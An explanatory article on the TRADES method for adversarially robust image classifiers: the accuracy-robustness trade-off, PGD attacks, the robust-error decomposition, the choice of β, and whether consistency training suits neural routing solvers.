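# TRADES and the accuracy-robustness trade-off: when a model's output should stay the same under perturbation and when it should change

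## Background: adversarial examples, training against them, and solvers that learn

TRADES is a method for training a classifier, a program that sorts inputs such as photographs into categories, so that its output changes little when someone alters the input slightly. Zhang, Xing and colleagues introduced it in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (2019). It belongs to the study of adversarial robustness, which grew out of the discovery that changes too small for a person to notice can make an otherwise accurate neural network give a wrong answer. Training against such changes helps, but the network then usually makes more mistakes on ordinary inputs. Researchers call this the accuracy-robustness trade-off.

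The method also assumes that a small change to the input doesn't change the correct answer. This is usually true for photographs. But people now also use neural networks to plan delivery routes, where a small change to the input can change the best answer.

### Probabilities, cross-entropy and KL divergence

A classifier takes an input and returns a probability for each label on a fixed list. Suppose the labels are cat, dog and horse, and the classifier returns 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 for a photograph. Its answer is the label with the highest probability, here cat.

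Training uses a number called the loss to measure how bad an output is. For classifiers, this is usually cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability on the correct label. The loss is −ln 0.7, or about 0.36, if the photograph shows a cat, and −ln 0.2, or about 1.61, if it shows a dog. A training program computes the gradient of the average loss, meaning the direction in which a small change to the network's weights would raise that loss fastest, and moves the weights a little the opposite way. It repeats this many thousands of times.

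KL divergence measures something else, namely how far one probability distribution p is from another distribution q:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_k p_k \ln\frac{p_k}{q_k}$$

Suppose a slight change to the photograph makes the network return 0.4, 0.5 and 0.1, so its answer flips to dog. With p as the first output and q as the second, the sum is 0.7 ln(0.7/0.4) + 0.2 ln(0.2/0.5) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.1), or about 0.21. Two equal distributions would give zero. The order matters slightly, since swapping p and q gives about 0.23.

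The KL divergence between the model's outputs on an input and on its altered copy does not depend on the correct label. In this example it is 0.21 whether the correct label is cat or dog, while the cross-entropy on the altered copy is 0.92 for cat and 0.69 for dog. The TRADES loss includes a label-free consistency term of this kind, which penalizes any difference between the two outputs.

### Adversarial examples and how to find them

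An adversarial example is an input that has been deliberately altered slightly so that a model gets it wrong. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) attributed this weakness to many small effects adding up. A linear model multiplies each input number by a weight and sums the results. Shifting every input number by a tiny amount ε, up where its weight is positive and down where it is negative, raises the sum by εmn, where n is the number of inputs and m is the average size of the weights. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 numbers, so if m is 0.1, shifting each number by about 3% of the brightness range moves the score by more than 9. Deep networks aren't linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they behave linearly enough for the same method to work.

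The fast gradient sign method is an attack that takes a single step. It computes how the loss would respond to a change in each pixel, then shifts every pixel by ε in the direction that raises the loss. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, with ε at a quarter of the range from black to white, one network misclassified 89.4% of the altered digits, with an average confidence of 97.6%. Random noise of the same size does far less harm because its effects mostly cancel. Training on such noise also does little to protect against the attack, and a network trained this way still misclassified 86.2% of the attacked digits.

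Goodfellow and colleagues argued that the label should stay the same under very small changes of this kind. A digital image often stores 8 bits per pixel, which discards all detail below 1/255 of the brightness range, so a classifier has no good reason to react to finer differences, at least where the classes are well separated. This argument doesn't extend to the customary limit for attacks on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. That limit is 8/255, eight times the precision of the pixels, and at that size the claim that the label stays the same rests on how the images look to people.

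The limit defines an ε-ball, the set of all inputs within distance ε of the original. Distance here usually means the largest change to any single pixel value. With ε = 8 on a scale from 0 to 255, a pixel of brightness 100 may end up anywhere from 92 to 108, and every other pixel may also change by up to 8. The ε-ball is the most common example of a perturbation set, which is the set of altered inputs an adversary may choose from.

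Trying every image in the ball is hopeless, so attackers search it with projected gradient descent, or PGD. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made this the standard tool. It works as follows, with the network's weights held fixed:

1. Start from a random point inside the ε-ball around the original image x.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the image, which gives for each pixel the direction that would make the loss worse.
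3. Move every pixel by a fixed step α in that direction. Only the sign of the gradient counts, so all pixels move equally far.
4. If a pixel has left the ball, put it back at the nearest permitted value. This is the projection. Then return to step 2.

In symbols, with y for the label, θ for the weights, L for the loss and Π for the projection:

$$x^{t+1}=\Pi\left(x^{t}+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\,\nabla_x L(\theta,x^{t},y)\right)$$

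For training on CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues used ε = 8 and seven steps of size 2. The pixel of brightness 100 might start at 103, move to 105 and 107, overshoot to 109, and go back to 108. (The name says descent although the loss goes up; the procedure descends on the negative of the loss.)

PGD is not guaranteed to find the worst image in the ball. Mądry and colleagues restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of several test images and found many different local maxima with very similar loss values. From this they conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better. The restarts are decent evidence for that, but they don't prove it, so a measured robustness figure always depends on the attack used, and a better attack can lower it.

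### Adversarial training and what it costs

Adversarial training puts the attack inside the training loop. Mądry and colleagues wrote it as a min-max problem:

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} L(\theta,x+\delta,y)\right]$$

The adversary solves the inner maximum by finding, for each training image x, the change δ that most increases the current network's loss, and the trainer solves the outer minimum by choosing weights that make this worst-case loss small on average. The program takes a batch of images, runs PGD on each one, updates the weights on the altered images, and repeats with fresh attacks on the new weights. This is slow. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) estimate that a training step with a ten-step attack takes about nine times as much computation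 as an ordinary one. Adversarial training also needs a larger network. Some of the small networks that Mądry and colleagues trained this way assigned every image to the same class.

The label y in the formula belongs to x, but the formula applies it unchanged to x + δ, and nobody checks whether it still fits the altered image. Goodfellow and colleagues acknowledged this in their own version of the method, which they compared to replacing the human labeller with "a heuristic labeler that copies labels from nearby points".

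Two error rates describe the result. Natural error is the probability that the classifier f gets an unaltered input wrong. Robust error is the probability that at least one point in the ε-ball around the input gets a wrong answer:

$$R_{\text{nat}}=\Pr[f(x)\ne y],\qquad R_{\text{rob}}=\Pr[\exists\,x'\text{ with }\|x'-x\|\le\varepsilon:\ f(x')\ne y]$$

Since the ball includes x, robust error is never lower than natural error. Papers often report accuracies instead, which are one minus these errors.

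In a well-known but now dated comparison, Zhang and colleagues reported that the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model of Mądry and colleagues had 87.30% natural accuracy and 47.04% robust accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack. A network with the architecture they used for TRADES reached 95.29% natural accuracy with standard training. Adversarial training therefore lowered natural accuracy by roughly eight points, and the model still misclassified more than half of the attacked images. Another defence in the comparison, which penalised a gradient instead of training on attacked images, had 95.34% natural accuracy but 0% robust accuracy.

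Even the 47.04% was somewhat too high. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks*, combined four attacks into one test, AutoAttack, and lowered the figure to 44.04%.

Defences have improved a lot since. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) compared 186 robust models from a public leaderboard with ordinary ones. The most robust CIFAR-10 model under the 8/255 limit, from 2024, has 93.6% natural and 75.28% robust accuracy. But on that benchmark, robust models still trail ordinary models of the same or a similar architecture by an average of 7.59 points of natural accuracy. Bunzel had to use a related architecture as the baseline for more than half of them, but the gap is similar, at 7.92 points, when only exact matches are counted.

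Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) proved in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* that, in a simple artificial setting, a model cannot become robust without losing accuracy. Their proof does not show that the same is true for photographs.

### Routing problems and neural solvers

In the travelling salesman problem, the input is a set of cities with the distances between them, and the task is to find the shortest loop that visits each city once. Ten cities allow 181,440 different loops, and twenty allow about 6 × 10¹⁶. No known method solves every case in a time that grows only polynomially with the number of cities.

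Vehicle routing adds a depot, customers with demands, and vehicles. Each vehicle leaves the depot, serves some customers and comes back. Every customer gets exactly one visit, and the total demand on a route may not exceed the vehicle's capacity. The aim is again the smallest total distance.

The usual score for a solution τ is the optimality gap, how much more it costs than the best solution τ*, as a percentage of the best cost:

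$$\text{gap}=\frac{c(\tau)-c(\tau^*)}{c(\tau^*)}\times 100\%$$

If the best tour has length 8.0 and a program finds one of length 8.2, the gap is 2.5%.

A neural solver is a neural network trained to output such solutions. Ba, Lin and colleagues (2026) counted 344 of these methods in *Survey on Neural Routing Solvers*. The first, from 2015, learned from labels, which were tours that another program had already found. Kwon, Choo and colleagues (2020) pointed out in *POMO* that optimal tours are hard to obtain but the length of any given tour is easy to compute, so the problem suits reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores. Their solver, POMO (Policy Optimization with Multiple Optima), became a common starting point for later work.

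POMO builds a tour one city at a time. At each step the network receives the map and the partial tour, and returns a probability for each unvisited city. The program picks a city, adds it to the tour, and continues until no city is left. The probability of the whole tour is the product of the probabilities of these choices.

To learn, the network produces many tours of the same map, each from a different starting city, and the program compares their lengths. Suppose that four tours have lengths 8.0, 8.4, 8.6 and 9.0, with an average of 8.5. The update makes the choices in the first two tours more likely and those in the last two less likely, in proportion to the distance from the average. With R(τ) for the reward, which is minus the length, and b for the average reward over the N tours of map s, the network moves its weights along

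$$\nabla_\theta J\approx\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(R(\tau^i)-b\right)\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta(\tau^i\mid s)$$

This is a version of REINFORCE, an old and simple reinforcement-learning algorithm. It uses no label y, and the optimal tour can remain unknown throughout training.

On random maps of 100 cities, an earlier training method for the same network gave an optimality gap of 3.51%. POMO's training reduced the gap to 1.07% with one tour per map, and to 0.14% when the program kept the best of many tours. Solving 10,000 maps this second way took about a minute. LKH3, a heuristic that experts designed by hand, took 25 minutes and had a gap of 0.00%.

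These results come from maps like those in training, so they make the method look better than it is. When Ba and colleagues tested how well solvers generalise to other instances, many did worse than simple rules such as always driving to the nearest unvisited city. Zhou, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Collaboration! Towards Robust Neural Methods for Routing Problems*, describe how the performance of neural solvers also drops sharply under carefully chosen changes to the map. In this field, an "attacker" is any method of generating instances on which the current model does badly, whether or not anyone intends harm. A dispatcher would want good routes on those instances too.

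### Should the output stay the same?

Whether it makes sense to carry the remedy over from images to routes depends on how altering the input affects the right answer. The right answer is the correct label or optimal solution for the input actually given, whether or not it has been altered. Some alterations are label-preserving, meaning they leave the right answer unchanged. A slightly noisy photograph of a cat is normally still a photograph of a cat, although Bartoldson and colleagues estimated that about one in ten attacked CIFAR-10 images no longer fits its original label. Routing also has label-preserving alterations, and POMO uses some of them. For example, mirroring the whole map doesn't change the best order of the cities.

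Moving a single city, by contrast, can change which tour is shortest, because two tours may be almost equally long. In vehicle routing, a small change can even make the old solution invalid. Suppose a van holds 50 crates and the orders on its route add up to exactly 50. If one customer orders one more crate, the plan has to change, and a solver that returns the old plan has failed even though its output is stable. Before training a solver with a consistency term, it is therefore necessary to check whether the output should stay the same under the alterations being used.

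## Build the TRADES loss and train with it

Zhang and colleagues derived the TRADES loss by splitting robust error into two parts and finding a trainable upper bound for each. They then trained networks to minimise the sum of these bounds. The derivation starts from the definition of robust error, which already assumes that the right answer stays the same under perturbation.

### Robust error has two parts

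In a problem with two labels, +1 and −1, the network returns a single score f(x) and predicts +1 if the score is zero or more and −1 if it is negative. If y is the correct label, a positive product f(x)y means the prediction is right. The points where the score is zero form the decision boundary, where the prediction flips. The model's boundary may differ from the one where the correct label changes.

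An input counts towards robust error if at least one point in its ε-ball gets a wrong answer. Sometimes the model gets the unaltered input wrong, and no adversary is needed. Otherwise the model gets the input right, but its decision boundary passes within ε, so that a small push takes the input across. Zhang and colleagues call the probability of this second case the boundary error:

$$R_{\text{bdy}}=\Pr[f(x)y>0\ \text{ and }\ \exists\,x'\text{ with }\|x'-x\|\le\varepsilon:\ f(x)f(x')\le 0]$$

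No input can fall under both cases, so the two errors simply add up:

$$R_{\text{rob}}=R_{\text{nat}}+R_{\text{bdy}}$$

The same split works for any number of classes. The adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model of Mądry and colleagues has a natural error of 12.70% and a robust error of 52.96%. The difference, 40.26%, is boundary error, the share of images that the model classifies correctly until they are attacked. Most of the robust error therefore comes from images that lie too close to the decision boundary.

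### From counting errors to a loss

A program can't train on these error rates directly, because a tiny change to the weights usually leaves every answer the same, so the gradient of the error count is zero. Finding the weights with the fewest errors is also NP-hard in general, even without an adversary, so no known method does it efficiently. The usual solution is to replace the error count with a surrogate loss φ, a function that changes gradually with the score. One example is the logistic loss, φ(α) = log₂(1 + e^−α), where α is the product f(x)y. It equals 1 when α is zero, falls towards 0 as the model becomes more confidently right, and rises above 1 when the model is wrong. It is therefore never smaller than the error count, which is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one.

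A surrogate is useful only if minimising it leads to the right classifier. Let η be the probability that the label at x is +1. Giving x the score α then has an average loss of ηφ(α) + (1 − η)φ(−α). The loss φ is classification-calibrated if, for every η other than one half, the lowest average loss with α on the wrong side of zero is strictly higher than the lowest average loss overall.

The hinge loss, φ(α) = max(1 − α, 0), is an example. Suppose η is 0.8. The best score is 1, with an average loss of 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 2 = 0.4. Among scores of zero or less, the best is zero, with an average loss of 1. Choosing the less probable label therefore adds at least 0.6 to the loss. It also raises the error rate at this input by 0.6, from 0.2 to 0.8. With the hinge loss, the smallest possible extra loss equals the extra error. For other losses the relationship varies, and a function called ψ gives the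 smallest extra loss for a given amount of extra error. Its inverse, ψ⁻¹, converts extra loss into an upper limit on extra error.

### What the two theorems establish

Write R_φ(f) for the average surrogate loss of the model, R*_φ for the lowest value it could have, and R*_nat for the natural error of the Bayes-optimal classifier, which always picks the most probable label given the input. Theorem 3.1 is an upper bound on how far robust error exceeds that best natural error:

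$$R_{\text{rob}}(f)-R^*_{\text{nat}}\ \le\ \psi^{-1}\!\left(R_\phi(f)-R^*_\phi\right)+\mathbb{E}\max_{\|x'-x\|\le\varepsilon}\phi\!\left(\frac{f(x')f(x)}{\lambda}\right)$$

It holds for any data distribution, any model and any positive number λ. The first term on the right limits the extra natural error, by calibration. The second limits the boundary error, and the proof gets there in two moves:

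1. Boundary error counts only the inputs that the model gets right. Drop that condition and count every input within ε of the boundary. The count can only go up.
2. An input is near the boundary when some x′ in its ball has a score of the opposite sign, which makes f(x′)f(x) negative. Dividing by λ doesn't change the sign. Since φ is at least 1 for negative arguments, its largest value over the ball is at least as large as the count.

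The first move also removes the label y. Boundary error depends on y because its definition requires the model to be right at x. After the move, the expression contains only the model's two scores, and the consistency term in TRADES comes from this expression.

Theorem 3.2 shows that the upper bound is tight, though only in the worst case. For any excess error θ between 0 and 1, there is a data distribution, a model and a λ for which the excess is exactly θ and the two sides of the bound are almost equal. So no smaller bound of the same form can hold for every distribution and every model.

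That is weaker than it may sound. To prove it, Zhang and colleagues construct a distribution with only two possible inputs, both more likely to be positive, and a model that always predicts "negative". This model has no decision boundary, so its boundary error is zero and all the excess error is natural error. A small enough λ makes the second term of the bound almost vanish. The proof doesn't establish how closely the second term follows boundary error in a network whose boundary runs between data points. It also doesn't show that training on the bound finds the best model, or that accuracy on photographs has to fall as robustness rises.

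Zhang and colleagues also checked the bound on a real task, telling handwritten 1s from 3s when an adversary may change each pixel by up to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. Across four values of λ, the right side exceeded the left by 0.0059 to 0.0068. They call this gap very small, but the left side was only 0.0057 to 0.0066, so the right side was about twice the left. The task was easy, with over 99% robust accuracy, and the gap could be quite different on a hard one.

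### The loss for many classes

To get from the theorem to something trainable, Zhang and colleagues leave out ψ⁻¹ and rely on λ to make up for it. For more than two classes they replace φ with a multi-class loss and move 1/λ from inside the function to the front, where it becomes the weight β. They describe the extension to many classes as a heuristic. The theorem is the motivation for the final loss, then, but doesn't strictly apply to it. In the form that people now use, the loss is

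$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[-\ln p_\theta(y\mid x)+\beta\max_{\|x'-x\|\le\varepsilon}\mathrm{KL}\big(p_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,p_\theta(\cdot\mid x')\big)\right]$$

p_θ(y | x) is the probability that the network with weights θ assigns to label y, and p_θ(· | x) is its probabilities for all labels. The first term is ordinary cross-entropy on the unaltered input. The second is the consistency term, the largest KL divergence between the output on x and the output on any altered copy in the ball.

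For the cat photograph in the background section, the cross-entropy on the original was 0.36, and the KL divergence between the outputs for the original and the altered copy was 0.21. If that copy is the worst in the ball and β = 6, the loss is about 0.36 + 1.25 = 1.61, and more than three quarters of it comes from the consistency term. A network that returned the same probabilities for every image would reduce that term to zero, so only the cross-entropy keeps the outputs informative.

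Zhang and colleagues wrote the divergence with the altered copy's output first, but their released code puts the unaltered input's output first, as above. Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019) point out this difference in *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness*. Zhang and colleagues allow either order.

### The training procedure

With the settings that Zhang and colleagues used for CIFAR-10, and pixel values on a scale from 0 to 1, training goes as follows:

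1. Give the network random weights, or start from a network that someone has already trained.
2. Read a batch of 128 images with their labels.
3. Make a copy x′ of each image x and add a small random number to every pixel value, drawn from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.001.
4. With the weights fixed, run PGD from x′ for ten steps of 0.007, with a limit of 0.031. Each step follows the gradient of the divergence between the outputs on x and x′, not that of the cross-entropy.
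5. Compute the loss: cross-entropy between the output on x and the label, plus β times the divergence between the outputs on x and on the final x′. Average it over the batch and move the weights to reduce it, with a learning rate of 0.1.
6. Go back to step 2, until the program has gone through the training set 100 times.

The random shift in step 3 looks like a detail, but the method fails without it. At x′ = x the two outputs are equal and their divergence is zero, which is the lowest value it can have. A smooth function is flat at its minimum. To see this for the KL divergence, write p_k for the fixed probabilities on x and q_k for those on x′. The gradient with respect to x′ is

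$$\nabla_{x'}\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)=-\sum_k \frac{p_k}{q_k}\nabla_{x'}q_k$$

When p and q are equal, every fraction is 1 and the sum becomes the gradient of the total probability. That total is always 1, so its gradient is zero. A search that started exactly at x would therefore return x, the consistency term would be zero, and the program would do ordinary training with extra computation. An attack on the label doesn't have this problem, because the cross-entropy at x is normally not at a minimum.

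The shift can be tiny, about a quarter of one brightness level in an 8-bit image. Step 4 uses only the sign of the gradient, so the first move has full length even if the slope is shallow. Like any PGD search, the ten steps find a bad altered copy but not necessarily the worst one, so the training loss may be lower than the loss in the formula.

Switching to TRADES takes little programming. Zhang, Yu and colleagues also released code in which a single function replaces the cross-entropy call in an existing training script. *SORA* (2026) and *TASER* (2026) still use TRADES with β = 6 and a ten-step search as a baseline for newer methods.

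### What the original experiments found

For the main CIFAR-10 experiment, Zhang and colleagues trained WRN-34-10, a large image classifier with the same architecture that Mądry and colleagues had used. They attacked it with PGD, using 20 steps of size 0.003 and the same perturbation limit as in training, 0.031. With β = 6, the network reached 84.92% natural accuracy and 56.61% robust accuracy. The table gives their results as errors and splits the robust error into its two parts.

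| Training method, CIFAR-10 | Natural error | Boundary error | Robust error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training on labels | 12.70% | 40.26% | 52.96% |
| Labels on both unaltered and attacked images | 14.75% | 39.36% | 54.11% |
| Consistency under random noise | 5.36% | 94.49% | 99.85% |
| TRADES, β = 1 | 11.36% | 39.50% | 50.86% |
| TRADES, β = 6 | 15.08% | 28.31% | 43.39% |

Raising β from 1 to 6 added 3.7 points of natural error and removed 11.2 points of boundary error, the trade-off expected from the derivation. A finer sweep over β on a smaller network follows the same pattern. The row for consistency under random noise is the clearest evidence that the search in step 4 matters. That method also penalises differences between outputs, but it perturbs the images at random instead of searching for a harmful perturbation, and it gave almost no protection.

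The first row of the table is for an existing model, so the comparison with adversarial training on labels needs some care. When Zhang and colleagues trained a network that way themselves, with the architecture they used for TRADES, they got 85.49% natural and 47.66% robust accuracy. Compared with that network, TRADES at β = 6 lost about half a point of natural accuracy and gained nine points of robust accuracy, which is a much better trade-off than the one in the table.

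Later attacks lowered the measured robust accuracy, though not by much. Zhang and colleagues published their trained models and invited others to attack them. A PGD attack with 1,000 steps reduced the CIFAR-10 model's accuracy to 56.43%, AutoAttack reduced it to 53.08%, and the best attack on their list, from December 2020, reduced it to 52.92%. AutoAttack is stronger than each attack it combines because, as Croce and Hein explain, attacks with similar success rates often succeed on different images. Under AutoAttack, TRADES kept a nine-point lead over the model of Mądry and colleagues.

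On MNIST, TRADES barely outperformed the label-trained model. With β = 6, a perturbation limit of 0.3 and a 40-step search in training, it reached 99.48% natural accuracy and 96.07% robust accuracy under a 40-step attack, compared with 99.36% and 96.01% for the label-trained model. Other researchers' attacks have since reduced the TRADES model's robust accuracy to 92.46%.

The method also won the defence track of the NeurIPS 2018 Adversarial Vision Challenge, which pitted submitted models against submitted attacks. The models had to classify small photographs into 200 classes. According to Brendel, Rauber and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Vision Challenge*, an attack received only the model's predicted label and could query the model at most 1,000 times per image. A model scored well if attackers needed large changes, measured by Euclidean distance, to make it fail. Zhang and colleagues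 came first among 352 participants, who made 1,995 submissions, and their model withstood changes 11.41% larger on average than the runner-up did. Brendel and colleagues also tested the three winning defences against attackers with full access to the network, and found that only a small part of the improvement carried over.

### Adversarial training, logit pairing and virtual adversarial training

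In both the search and the training, TRADES compares the output on the altered copy with the output on the original, while adversarial training on labels compares it with the label. Suppose the network classifies a photograph of a cat as a dog. Adversarial training moves the output on the altered copy towards "cat". The consistency term in TRADES moves it towards the output on the original, which is currently "dog", and only the cross-entropy on the original moves the answer towards "cat".

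Even so, the two losses are closely related. Pang, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition*, replaced the KL divergence in both with a distance metric, which is symmetric and satisfies the triangle inequality (the distance between two points is never more than the distance through a third). They proved that, for any β of at least 1, the TRADES loss is then at least as large as the adversarial training loss and at most 1 + 2β times as large. The proof applies the triangle inequality to the true label distribution, the output on x and the output on x′. With β = 6 the factor is 13, so the two losses can still produce quite different networks. The KL divergence isn't a metric, so the proof doesn't cover the losses used in practice and is only a guide to how they relate.

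A consistency term doesn't guarantee robustness. Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow (2018) used one in an earlier method, described in *Adversarial Logit Pairing*. They trained on labels for both unaltered and attacked images and penalized the distance between the two sets of logits, the raw scores that a network converts into probabilities. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, with a limit of 16/255, they reported 27.9% accuracy under attack, against 3.9% without the penalty, but their attacks ran for at most ten steps. In *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018) ran PGD for up to 1,000 steps on the released model, and accuracy fell to 0.6%. Kannan and colleagues replied that their results came from other, unreleased models. On the released one, the penalty had made the loss bumpier around the images, so the attack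 needed more steps but still succeeded.

Engstrom and colleagues noted that logit pairing departs from the min-max problem of adversarial training by including a loss on unaltered images and by training against attacks that aim for one particular wrong class. TRADES also includes a loss on unaltered images, yet years of stronger attacks lowered its CIFAR-10 result by less than four points, so that alone probably doesn't explain logit pairing's collapse. Zhang and colleagues instead stress that TRADES uses a calibrated loss for its consistency term, and that its search maximises the same difference that training then reduces. Both are plausible reasons why TRADES held up better, but their experiments don't separate the two effects.

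Kannan and colleagues also tried pairing unaltered images at random, mostly from different classes, and penalising differences between their logits. They were surprised to measure high robustness on MNIST and on SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers. The right answers in such a pair usually differ, so the penalty can't have been teaching the network which differences to ignore, which is the usual reason for encouraging consistency. They guessed that it made the logits smaller and the network less overconfident. Given what happened to the ImageNet result, those robustness figures should be treated with caution.

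The closest method to the TRADES term is older and was designed instead to reduce mistakes on ordinary inputs, especially where labels are scarce. *Distributional Smoothing with Virtual Adversarial Training* (Miyato, Maeda and colleagues, 2015) searches for the small change that most alters the model's own output, without using the label, and penalises the resulting difference. *Virtual Adversarial Training* (Miyato, Maeda and colleagues, 2017) addresses the same flat spot at x′ = x. Very close to x, the divergence for a change r is about ½rᵀHr, where H is the divergence's matrix of second derivatives, and the worst direction is the one in which the divergence curves most. The method starts from a random direction and estimates the worst one with a single gradient computation, whereas TRADES takes ten steps.

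Virtual adversarial training also treats the output on the unaltered input as a fixed target, so gradients flow only through the output on the altered copy. In TRADES they flow through both outputs, so a network may reduce the TRADES term partly by becoming less sure about the original image.

A label-free consistency term doesn't always reduce accuracy. In experiments by Miyato and colleagues on CIFAR-10 with all 50,000 labels, adding one lowered natural error from 6.67% to 5.81%. The TRADES experiments, where accuracy did fall, used a perturbation search and a perturbation set chosen to make the model withstand attacks.

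### Training on images without labels

The consistency term compares two outputs of the same network, so it can be computed on unlabelled images. Zhang and colleagues noted that more unlabelled images would give a better estimate of the term's average over the data. Carmon and colleagues argued more generally that learning to be stable "should not inherently require labels".

They tested this by adding 500,000 unlabelled images to the CIFAR-10 training set. They trained an ordinary classifier on the labelled images, used it to label the extra ones, and then trained a new network on all the images with the TRADES loss. This network reached 89.7% natural and 62.5% robust accuracy, compared with 84.9% and 55.4% for the original TRADES model under the same set of attacks. Training on the same extra images without the consistency term gave 96.4% natural accuracy but no robustness.

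Besides the label-free term, this method uses a cross-entropy term that needs the guessed labels, but the quality of those labels seems to matter little. Carmon and colleagues hid the labels of 531,000 extra SVHN images. Adding these images to training raised robust accuracy by 4 to 10 points over training on the labelled set alone, and restoring the true labels added at most one more point. *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?* (2019) independently reached the same conclusion.

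### Where the loss assumes that the answer stays the same

All of this assumes that the right answer is the same throughout the ε-ball. Robust error compares the model's answer at x′ with y, the label of x. If the right answer at x′ differs from y, robust error counts the right answer as a mistake and y as correct. In a toy example by Zhang and colleagues, where labels alternate along a line, the Bayes-optimal classifier has a natural error of zero and a robust error of 100%.

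Boundary error has the same problem. It counts every correctly classified input within ε of the model's decision boundary, whether or not the right answer changes there. Suppose two classes meet at some point, with inputs on both sides, and the model's boundary is exactly where they meet. All the inputs within ε of that point count as boundary error. Training can reduce the count only by moving the boundary away from the correct place or removing it.

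The consistency term doesn't use the right answer. If an alteration to the cat photograph really makes the animal look more like a dog, the true probabilities might be 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 for the original and 0.4, 0.5 and 0.1 for the altered copy. At β = 6, the penalty is 1.25 for a network that gets both exactly right and zero for one that repeats its first output.

Pang and colleagues described the general form of this problem as a paradox: under the usual definition of robust error, a model that outputs the true label probabilities is not optimally robust. They demonstrated this on an artificial problem with a single input number and known true probabilities. A small network adversarially trained on 60,000 examples did not converge to the true probability curve, even though it had ample data. That experiment used the label-based loss, but they cite earlier work that observed the same excessive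 smoothing with TRADES.

Measuring stability takes no labels, as Carmon and colleagues point out, but whether the output at x′ should be stable depends on the right answer at x′, which extra unlabelled images don't supply. Robust accuracy doesn't reveal this problem either, because the attacks used to compute the benchmark figures also keep y fixed across the ball. A network that keeps its original prediction when the right answer has changed is therefore scored as correct.

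## Choose the weight β and check the gain

Small changes to a photograph usually don't change the right answer, so for images, choosing β mostly means deciding how much natural accuracy to give up for robustness. A sweep over β measures this trade-off, but only a strong attack can show whether the gain in robustness is real.

### What each step in β costs and buys

In 2019 Zhang and colleagues trained ResNet-18, a smaller classifier than the one in their main experiment, on CIFAR-10 with ten values of β. They measured robust accuracy with a 20-step PGD attack. The table shows the clean accuracy lost and the robust accuracy gained with each increase in β, in percentage points.

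| Change in β | Natural accuracy | Robust accuracy | Cost | Gain | Break-even |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 to 1 | 91.31% → 87.01% | 26.53% → 44.68% | 4.30 | 18.15 | 19% |
| 1 to 2 | 87.01% → 85.22% | 44.68% → 48.22% | 1.79 | 3.54 | 34% |
| 2 to 3 | 85.22% → 83.82% | 48.22% → 49.67% | 1.40 | 1.45 | 49% |
| 3 to 4 | 83.82% → 82.90% | 49.67% → 50.25% | 0.92 | 0.58 | 61% |
| 4 to 5 | 82.90% → 81.72% | 50.25% → 50.64% | 1.18 | 0.39 | 75% |

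The break-even column assumes that an adversary attacks a share q of the inputs. Overall accuracy is then (1 − q) times natural accuracy plus q times robust accuracy. Raising β improves it if q is larger than loss/(loss + gain), where loss is the drop in natural accuracy and gain is the rise in robust accuracy. Going from β = 1 to β = 2 improves overall accuracy if the adversary attacks more than about a third of the inputs. This is a rough guide, since an adversary who finds a model easy to fool may attack it more often, and some mistakes matter more than others.

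At low β, robust accuracy rises much faster than natural accuracy falls. Raising β from 0.1 to 0.2 adds 11.18 points of robust accuracy and lowers natural accuracy by 1.75 points. Above β = 3, each step loses more natural accuracy than it adds in robust accuracy. The last step adds 0.39 points of robust accuracy, which is hardly larger than the spread of 0.33 points that Zhang and colleagues report at β = 5.

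Another way to choose β is to combine the two accuracies into one score. *Improving the Robustness/Accuracy Tradeoff Against Adversarial Attacks Using Information Bottleneck Distillation* (2026) uses their harmonic mean, twice their product divided by their sum, which penalises a model that is weak on either. For the 2019 sweep, it is 59.0 at β = 1 and peaks at 62.6 at β = 4. But near that peak, one point of robust accuracy raises the score as much as 2.7 points of natural accuracy. Using this score therefore amounts to assuming that an adversary attacks almost three quarters of the inputs, a larger share than most systems face.

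On MNIST, with a perturbation limit of 0.1, raising β from 0.1 to 5 lowered natural accuracy only from 99.41% to 99.16% and raised robust accuracy from 91.09% to 95.65%. Natural error still rose by about two fifths, from 0.59% to 0.84%. Robust accuracy rose about 18 points for each point of natural accuracy lost, compared with 2.5 over the same range of β on CIFAR-10. Zhang and colleagues suggest the difference arises because MNIST is an easier task. The trade-off depends on the data, so it makes sense to repeat the sweep on your own dataset.

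Zhang and colleagues recommend a β between 1 and 10, and later work often stays close to the 6 they used. *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) uses 5. In *MLS-Bench* (2026), which tests whether AI systems can improve machine-learning methods, the agent Qwen 3.6 Plus wrote a variant of TRADES for adversarial training and gave its consistency term a weight of 6.

### How a robustness figure can be false

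An attack may fail because the ball contains no harmful image or because the attack missed one. PGD follows the gradient, so it gets stuck when the loss around an image has many small bumps, as happened with logit pairing. Researchers call this gradient masking. The model looks robust when tested with PGD, but an attack that searches differently still finds harmful images.

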